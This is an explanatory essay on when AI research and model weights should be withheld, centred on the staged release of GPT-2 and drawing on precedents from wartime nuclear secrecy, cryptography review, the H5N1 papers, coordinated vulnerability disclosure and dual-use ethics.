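# When to restrict access to AI research: principles from law, ethics, security and machine learning

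## What does it mean to restrict access to AI research?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish most of what they find and often give away the software that goes with it. An access restriction is any limit on who may see, obtain or use AI research or an AI model, what they may do with it, or when. A company that publishes a paper but keeps the software to itself has restricted access. So has a university team that sends its software only to colleagues who ask for it.

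The main worry behind restricting access to AI research is misuse, the intentional use of AI to cause harm. Much AI research is dual use, meaning that people can use it to do good or serious harm. For example, a program that holds a convincing conversation can support or manipulate thousands of people at a time. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold research, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which motive is behind a restriction.

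### What a project produces

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which a program (the model) acquires its abilities from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. A research project usually ends in a paper of about eight pages for one of the field's big conferences. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which is based partly on interviews with AI researchers, describes what researchers share along with the paper. They upload their code, the instructions for training and testing the model, to a public site such as GitHub. Colleagues also expect them to share any training data they assembled themselves. Where training is expensive, they upload the trained model, which in practice means a file that defines the model's structure and a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how strongly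 the model's artificial neurons affect one another. Anyone who has a copy of the model can run and alter it without the developer's involvement.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The alternative is a hosted service, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and users send requests and get answers back. This arrangement is known as structured access.

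Withholding a model's weights matters more when they are expensive to reproduce. Shevlane's rough formula is that a trained model equals code plus data plus compute, meaning processing power. For a small model, the paper and code are nearly as good as the model, since a student can rerun the training. Most people can't afford the training run for a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. The developer of a frontier model could therefore publish the idea in full and still keep the capability scarce, at least until compute gets cheaper.

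Different parts of a research project also help different kinds of wrongdoer. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three hazards in research on machine-made video, audio, images and text. Finished software is a "product hazard" because it helps people who have little technical skill or only a passing wish to do harm. Code, models and training data are a "data hazard" because they help someone who has some skill but no research team. An idea alone can be an "attention hazard" if it alerts a fraudster that voice cloning would work in phone scams. The remedies can conflict, since silence about voice cloning keeps the idea from the fraudster but also gives telephone companies less reason to make caller numbers harder to fake.

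Nobody can recall model weights after their release, because copies remain on machines the developer has no access to. With a hosted service, the developer can add a filter, cut off a customer, replace the model or shut the service down, although it can't take back what users have already made. The law professor Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, points out that a laboratory can always release withheld work later but can't undo a release. Crootof also warns against relying too heavily on this argument for withholding, since a strict rule of withholding anything with unknown effects would hold up a great deal of useful work.

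Ovadya and Whittlestone call this one-way movement the "access ratchet", and they describe more stages than secret and public. Wrongdoers must learn that a capability exists, then get it working, then find it worth using. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years by 2019 without anyone turning it into an easy product, which in their view made harmful use vastly less likely. By contrast, researchers had been able to make fairly good fake photographs of faces for well over a year when websites appeared that produced them for any visitor, ready to use on a fake account. So the fact that nobody has misused a capability yet is weak evidence by itself that nobody will, because a lot depends on which of these steps remain.

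### Openness as the default

Machine learning has a strong norm of openness. According to Crootof, the field's early leaders deliberately created it so that others could check each advance and build on it. Institutions such as NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, support the norm by asking authors to submit their code, and reviewers look favorably on a link to it. When the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched with closed access, it faced a backlash from researchers.

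Sharing research spreads its benefits beyond the laboratory that did it and lets outsiders check its claims. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that they were sceptical of other people's advances until it was possible to probe them and build on them. But the student also recognised that by the time open testing has shown that a model can be misused, it is too late. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that restriction could leave a few research groups in control of how the technology develops, and that secrecy could alarm the public by making advances look more threatening than they are.

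AI research has never been completely open. Researchers at Google and Facebook use in-house datasets that they do not share, and few teams publish everything others would need to replicate their work easily.

### Three dimensions and five questions

The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, contains two principles that conflict over access to research. Its prudence principle supports restricting open access when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety, but its democratic participation principle would keep AI research open to everyone. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) starts from this conflict and tries to avoid treating the choice as one between "open" and "closed", because any release involves decisions along three dimensions.

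A developer can restrict access to AI research by limiting what it releases, when, and to whom. It might release an outline of the idea, a detailed paper, code, data, the weights of a weaker or stronger model, or a running system. It can do so at once, on a fixed date, after a periodic review, or when some event occurs, such as another group publicizing the same technique. In a staged release, it puts out smaller or weaker versions first and watches the effects before releasing more. The audience can range from the whole public, to people who apply and are approved, to an informal circle of trusted groups. These choices can be combined freely, so research can be partly released. For example, a laboratory might publish a paper today, send the weights to ten teams next month and open them to everyone in a year.

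These options answer only the first of five questions that Whittlestone and Ovadya want the field to settle:

1. What ways of releasing research are there?
2. Which circumstances call for which way?
3. What process should lead to the decision?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage all of this, and pay for it?

They suspect that most disagreements about restricting access stem from specific beliefs rather than a general preference for openness or caution. People disagree about how the risk of misuse compares with the risks of restriction, whether restriction works when another group can repeat the research, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon enough to make it worth practising restriction now. All three disagreements flared up in 2019 over GPT-2, a program that generated text.

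### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced a language model named GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that the model learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote reasonable text about half the time. It also repeated itself and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, which trick readers into giving up passwords or money.

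The company had trained four sizes of the model. It published a paper, the smallest size and the code for generating text with it, and it kept back the dataset, the training code and the other three sets of weights. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. The hope was to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to talk. The rest came out over nine months:

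| Date in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Released or shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; larger models for selected partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

(The February announcement and the May update gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million; OpenAI's later posts use the figures in the table.)

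Fear of this model was only part of OpenAI's motive. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic. Progress was fast, the member said, and the field would not be ready five years later, when it mattered, unless it started changing its publication habits while the idea still seemed like a joke. OpenAI's staff had also noticed a Google post that listed long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related model, and they wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did.

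Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold its GPT-2 model. François Chollet, who founded the software library Keras, called it fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported, adding that outsiders could not fully verify the results. Others proposed renaming the company ClosedAI. The digital rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was correct, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without supporting the claim. Some also complained on technical grounds that GPT-2 used mainstream methods and beat earlier models only modestly. One researcher joked on Twitter that an improvement of 0.8 on a standard test had apparently made it dangerous. Shevlane explains the strong reaction persuasively. Researchers earn credit for new capabilities, so a laboratory that calls its own work new and dangerous will sound as if it is claiming a breakthrough.

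Some of the argument was calmer. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, made a case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, ran essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for release. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued against it, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

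### A review panel over dinner

In early March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and other interested groups, co-hosted a dinner with OpenAI to find out whether review before publication could work. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical advance that had possible malicious uses and came with a paper, code, training data and a trained model. The cases were breakthroughs in video generation, automatic detection of software vulnerabilities, and conversation and reading comprehension.

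Panels repeatedly asked how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, and whether anyone could separate the bad uses from the good. (Crootof's later, longer list includes the permanence of the harm and the benefits lost by not publishing.) The panels also noted that other laboratories might be only months behind, in which case refusing to publish only delays access, and the value of the delay lies in the defences built in the meantime. Many thought it easier to prevent problems when designing a project than after finishing it.

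A short survey of 20 AI researchers followed, though Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific. The researchers fell into three groups. One held that openness remains best in almost all cases, another that review before publication might be appropriate and useful, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricts openness at all, it should have common norms rather than leave each organisation to design its own. This consensus is weaker than it sounds, because nobody had to say which norms the field should adopt.

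### Who followed and who didn't

The staged release of GPT-2 could only work while nobody else released an equivalent model, and several developers held back. Hugging Face, which was publicly committed to open-source AI, decided not to release anything bigger than OpenAI had. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did the same out of respect for colleagues, though it said people overemphasised the risk of fake news. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and withheld the weights, but it published the training code, so anyone with enough of its chips could train a similar model.

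OpenAI's terms of access pushed others towards replicating its models. Its partners could use the larger models only for an agreed project, and by August it had named four: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group a demo of a smaller model, without the weights. The group could not do its research with that, so it built its own model, Grover, which it announced in late May. Grover generated fake news, and people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The group withheld the largest version from the public but gave it to researchers who emailed, after a quick web search of their names. In September, the group released it to everyone.

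Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The work had taken about 200 hours and some $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. His copy later turned out to be much weaker than the original. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, talked him through the dangers of disinformation, but Leahy still leaned towards release. A call with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build very advanced AI safely, persuaded him not to. The researcher granted that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but wanted a habit of caution to take root before more powerful systems arrived. Leahy did not want to be known as the first person to break it.

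On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a language model the size of the full GPT-2, though it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replica. *OpenGPT-2* described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had built it. The team estimated that training cost about $50,000 in computing, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could do it for under $10,000. The team argued that release was reasonable because so many others could do the same and because such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. In September the software company Salesforce published a model of 1.6 billion parameters that was easier to steer than GPT-2.

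Shevlane judges the restriction a "partial success" because it was about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar to the full model. That seems right as a measure of delay, but whether the delay prevented any harm is much harder to establish.

### What OpenAI found

The full model came out on 5 November, to headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). By then a rough equivalent had been public for more than ten weeks. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. The senior member Shevlane interviewed admitted that the spread of similar models had also influenced the decision.

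OpenAI's partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at Middlebury further trained GPT-2 on the writings of four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. OpenAI also tested the model for gender, racial and religious bias, and concluded that the field lacked standards for studying such bias.

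Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had written in its August post that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If ten posts in a thousand are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both machine and human posts will catch nine or ten of the machine's posts and wrongly flag about fifty written by people.

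OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused, only some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of strong evidence could mean that the alarm was false, but it is equally consistent with misuse that nobody noticed or a model too unreliable to be useful to criminals. OpenAI expected the danger to grow as such models became more coherent.

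GPT-2 is far weaker than today's models. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes code by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that retrains the smallest version from scratch on a single server. GPT-2 matters now because of its place in the debate about openness. Parts of the field had already been arguing about openness for some years, as Leibowicz and colleagues note, but OpenAI's decision sped up the argument and gave it a concrete case. Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, returned to the decision in 2024 in an essay summarised in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He concluded that someone can be right about what will eventually go wrong and still misjudge when it will happen and how bad it will be, which is a problem for anyone who wants to justify a policy today by a danger they imagine for later. Clark still stood by one recommendation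 from 2019, that governments should monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

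## How have other fields handled dangerous research?

Physicists, cryptographers, biologists and computer security specialists had to choose between publishing and withholding dangerous research before AI researchers did, and people who propose rules for AI often borrow from them. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology before recommending, among other things, that AI laboratories store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped archives. A similar archive dates from 1939, when a few physicists tried to keep Nazi Germany from learning how to build an atomic bomb.

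### Nuclear physics

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933. He thought that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, might break up another nucleus and release more neutrons, which would break up more nuclei in a chain reaction. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only among themselves, in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind at the time.

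In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium. Nobody yet knew whether this fission released enough new neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

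By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found about two new neutrons per fission, barely enough for a chain reaction. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay them. Szilard's group then proposed a general scheme in which physicists would submit papers as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who was first, but journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

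Two prominent British physicists promised support, and so did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr agreed too, though he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the secret. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They had already reported that fission releases neutrons. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia, and they feared that losing credit would cost them funding for nuclear power. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had beaten them to their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart holds that this paper prompted official research programs in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

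The second attempt, in 1940, went better. Szilard first held back his own calculation that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work. After the editor of the *Physical Review* acknowledged receiving it in February (Tate, 1940), Szilard asked him not to print it. Then Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Their result meant that graphite, a common form of carbon, could serve as the moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. When Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the number, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually sided with Szilard.

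The US government had declined to get involved, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium without noticing its relevance to bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was writing to journal editors to propose that they send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account published in 1945, Breit circulated each doubtful paper to the members and told the editor what they had decided. Smyth calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful. It was still nominally in force in June 1945, though by then most American physicists were doing war work and hardly any papers came in.

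It is much less clear that this secrecy held Germany back. The usual argument rests on Fermi's carbon measurement. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and Germany turned to heavy water, a rare substance it never got enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of proposals to classify AI research, quotes a similar account.

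Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, drawing on the German reports. Bothe's figure for pure carbon was more than twice the modern one, but he was right that German graphite was unsuitable. It contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered. A colleague of Bothe's had detected the boron by April 1941, and a German army review of February 1942 acknowledged it and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Siemens, the German supplier, had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940, about three months before Fermi's measurement.

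So the Germans would have learned from the withheld number that carbon could work in principle, which their own Werner Heisenberg had already predicted, but they would still have lacked the material. Publication might still have led them to study graphite for longer. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) sensibly concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

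The secrecy around nuclear research also helped reveal it. According to Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build its own. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

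The physicists had set no date for ending the restriction. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reconstructs from letters how it ended. In March 1946 Tate, still the editor, sent 18 withheld papers to be printed and gave the president of the American Physical Society a chance to object. The president replied that further delay would do "actual harm" to research, but suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had just stopped chairing the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman answered that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to consult anyone, though it would be prudent. Many of the papers appeared in April, including two on the discovery of plutonium that had been delayed five years. Their authors still received credit for the work, and two of them, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. Congress replaced voluntary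 secrecy about atomic weapons with law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

### Cryptography

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles behind modern encryption. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute, the NSA accepted that they had used no secret material but still regarded the technique as classified. The next year an NSA employee wrote to warn an engineering society that a planned symposium might break the law on arms exports. Hellman presented his students' papers for them, because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution. The government took no action, and the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency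 had prompted the letter.

Inman first tried to get a law restricting such research and failed. The NSA then turned to a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, with its own general counsel as a member. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had not been able to judge how much secrecy was needed. None had sought clearance to see secret evidence. The group agreed instead that the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals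 had to take part or comply.

George Davida, a computer scientist, was the only dissenter. The government had already ordered him to keep one of his inventions secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, though it withdrew the order after protests. Davida doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about actual code systems, and he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

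By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found a security problem in two, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

Accounts conflict about what happened next. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) declared that the system had already failed because researchers ignored it. That seems inconsistent with the 46 papers submitted in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says that the procedure was still in effect, and that it had led to only a few requests for changes and had no apparent long-term chilling effect on research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Perhaps nobody formally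 abolished the review, but fewer and fewer people used it.

One episode suggests how the system lost its influence. Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had spoken for in 1977, wrote a paper on new encryption methods while working with Xerox. The company showed it to officials because it wanted an export licence for a program. Xerox told The New York Times (*Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, 1989) that the NSA had asked it not to publish, but the NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. The system relied on consent, so it could not stop John Gilmore, a programmer who later co-founded the EFF and had obtained a copy from one of Merkle's reviewers. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), Gilmore announced the paper's release online and pointed out that no law let the NSA stop Xerox from publishing. He also alleged that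 the agency had threatened to take its business elsewhere, whereas Xerox said that publication was its own decision.

Inman recalled that the NSA also lost less intelligence than he had feared, because foreign governments and others were slow to adopt strong encryption. Meanwhile, businesses' need for encryption grew, as Hellman had predicted. Inman said in 2014 that if he faced the choice again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies and government.

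### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, mostly from birds. The experiments suggested that a few mutations might let the virus spread easily from person to person.

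The US government had helped fund both projects. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what to do about the papers, which were under review at *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this, but both journals held the papers while the government looked for a way to get the full versions to scientists and health officials who needed them.

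It did not find one in time. In February 2012 attendees at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu researchers and officials, concluded that partial publication was impractical and favoured publishing everything after a delay. By then 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced a halt to experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible, to give governments time to discuss the risks. The halt was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

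At the end of March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. Most members now thought the details would not immediately enable misuse and could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the agenda had been designed to produce that result. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

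The restriction delayed publication of the methods by about half a year but failed to keep them secret. It also started very late, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, before the board gave any advice. A more lasting effect was that the United States began to review such work before it produced a paper. A policy of March 2012 told federal agencies to look for seven kinds of worrying experiment in the research they funded on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. From 2014 to 2017 the government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, then resumed it with a special review.

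In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days. Until a new policy was in place, the order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could do serious harm by making a microbe or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. It also ended federal funding for such research in countries of concern, including China. These rules mainly control funding, which lets the government act before there is a dangerous result to hide, but they have much less effect on laboratories that don't rely on federal money.

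### Software flaws

Computer security researchers regularly find flaws that let attackers break into computers. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, but keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. In the 1990s many researchers published full details immediately, often because vendors had ignored private warnings. The compromise that followed is called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor and sets a publication date, which gives the vendor time to fix it.

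The disclosure deadline varies by organization. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, adopted a default of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, has used 120. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Project Zero shortens the period to seven days. In 2021 it began waiting 30 days after a timely fix before publishing technical details, so that users could install the update.

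If the vendor does nothing, the researcher publishes anyway. Users then know they are exposed and can switch the software off or guard against attack. The next vendor also has a reason to take the deadline seriously. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix. Microsoft, which had asked Google to wait, accused it of putting a "gotcha" ahead of customers. A month later Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix on the way.

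Deadlines seem to speed up repairs. By Google's count, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Vendors may have improved for other reasons, and the figures cover only the companies that Project Zero investigates. Secrecy is hard to maintain when many people have to work on a repair. Google researchers reported the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre to chip makers in June 2017, and the companies agreed to disclose them on 9 January 2018. They had to do so six days early because outsiders had guessed what was wrong from unusual changes to the Linux operating system, much as Flerov had drawn his conclusion from missing articles.

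### Why restraint held or failed

Restricting research is easier when few people can repeat the work, but the 1939 case shows that a small number may not be enough. Weart counts only two groups then running the crucial neutron experiment, in New York and Paris, and the scheme failed because one of them refused. A year later Breit's committee had to control only American journals, and nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office. Cryptography also began with only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that other sciences lacked this advantage, and within a few years cryptography was losing it too. The AI researchers who held back copies of GPT-2 were in a weaker position than the physicists or cryptographers, since two master's students could train a replica.

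Physicists agreed on the danger only after war made it vivid. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". Cryptographers never reached such agreement. Hellman thought that weak commercial encryption itself threatened national security, so he saw the same kind of danger in withholding research as in publishing it. The flu board's members could not agree even about a single paper when they reviewed it a second time.

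Researchers were also more willing to accept a judge who understood the work and shared their interests. Breit's committee consisted of physicists who had to hold back their own papers too. The NSA had the expertise, but it was protecting its ability to read other people's messages and often could not explain its reasons. When Hellman tried to avoid sensitive areas, NSA staff would not tell him which areas were sensitive. The flu board had experts and could explain its reasons, but it reviewed the work after the experiments were over and had no way to get the details to the people who needed them.

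Only computer security set a date in advance for when researchers could publish. Under an open-ended restriction, authors give up credit for an unknown period, which is hardest on people at the start of their careers. Szilard saw this and suggested topping up the salaries of young physicists who held back their papers. A deadline makes it easier for researchers to hold back their work, and nobody has to trust the vendor's judgement about when to publish. However, a temporary delay reduces the danger only if someone can use the time to repair the flaw, and for some AI risks there may be nothing comparable to repair.

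## Is it wrong to publish work that others may misuse?

The physicists and flu researchers who argued about publication faced what ethicists call a dual-use dilemma, in which the same research could do good or be used by other people to do serious harm. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) illustrates this with an accident. Australian scientists wanted a contraceptive to control plagues of mice, so they added one gene to a mild mousepox virus. According to a later article, *Dual-use decision making*, the new virus killed all the ordinary mice, all the vaccinated ones and 60% of those with genetic resistance. The scientists published this in 2001. The same change might let smallpox, a related virus, overcome its vaccine. The method was in standard textbooks, but anyone trying it on smallpox would need the virus,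 which officially exists in only two laboratories.

Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research, because they regard free inquiry as a human right. They think the right to life can override it, but anyone who wants to censor a paper has to show that its particular findings carry a high risk of misuse, not just that the field is dangerous. They worry more about findings that a wrongdoer could use directly than about findings that would first need a lot of further research. By that test, the weights of a model that already writes convincing scam messages are a bigger concern than a paper about a new way of training models.

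Miller and Selgelid also advise researchers to look for a way around the dilemma before accepting a trade-off. For instance, a journal could print a finding without the methods, and scientists with security clearance could get the methods to check it. The US government tried something similar with the bird flu papers but couldn't set it up in time. Withholding the methods also fails when the idea alone is enough for a skilled reader, as they acknowledge. AI developers have an easier option called structured access, which lets people use a model without having a copy of it.

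### Information hazards

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, uses that term for risks that come from spreading true information. He classifies the risks without trying to settle how they compare with the benefits. Several of his types apply to AI:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or, in AI, a model's weights.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which a capable person can develop without the details. Just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it.
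- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and a wrongdoer who learns which ones worry the experts has less searching to do.
- A development hazard comes from progress in a whole field, which can give people dangerous new powers even if no particular enemy is waiting for them.

Bostrom also lists the hazard of an advanced AI program that is dangerous because of its own intelligence. This differs from misuse, but research that makes such a program possible would be a development hazard.

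The staged release of GPT-2 shows how reducing one hazard can increase another. OpenAI limited the data hazard by withholding the weights, but when it announced that it had done so because they were dangerous, it told everyone that the model was worth copying. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires in this way, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. OpenAI could have kept quiet, but then nobody outside could have questioned its decision.

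### How far a researcher answers for a stranger's choice

One might argue that a researcher is not responsible when someone uses a published model to commit fraud, because that person chose to do so. A similar view, scientific isolationism, holds that scientists may decide what to study and publish without judging how people are likely to use it. Douglas (2014) examines this view in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, came close to it when he said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

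Douglas compares scientists with companies that make weapons, or cleaning chemicals that can also be used to make illegal drugs. Even if these companies intend no harm and somebody else commits the crime, most people think they should consider what their customers are likely to do. Douglas accepts that the lack of intention may weaken this duty, but denies that it removes the duty entirely. The comparison is imperfect because a chemical company can turn away a suspicious customer, whereas a scientist can't choose who reads a published paper. If anything, this gives the scientist more reason to consider misuse before publishing.

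Douglas argues that the uses of knowledge matter even if knowledge, unlike a chemical, is valuable in itself. That value would make the uses irrelevant only if it outweighed everything else. In that case, society should pay for hospitals and schools only as far as they help science, which hardly anyone believes.

Uncertainty is a better excuse. Miller and Selgelid doubt that anyone could realistically have predicted the mousepox result. But this excuses the experiment more than the publication, because by then the scientists knew what they had found, though they could still be unsure how others would use it. Douglas thinks a researcher knows enough to worry when there is a clear route from the finding to the harm and evidence that somebody wants to take it. This standard matters for AI because anyone can foresee that someone will misuse a general-purpose model. If that were enough to make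 the developer responsible, the inventor of the telephone would be responsible for its misuse too. A developer who knows that a model gives working instructions for a specific attack is harder to excuse.

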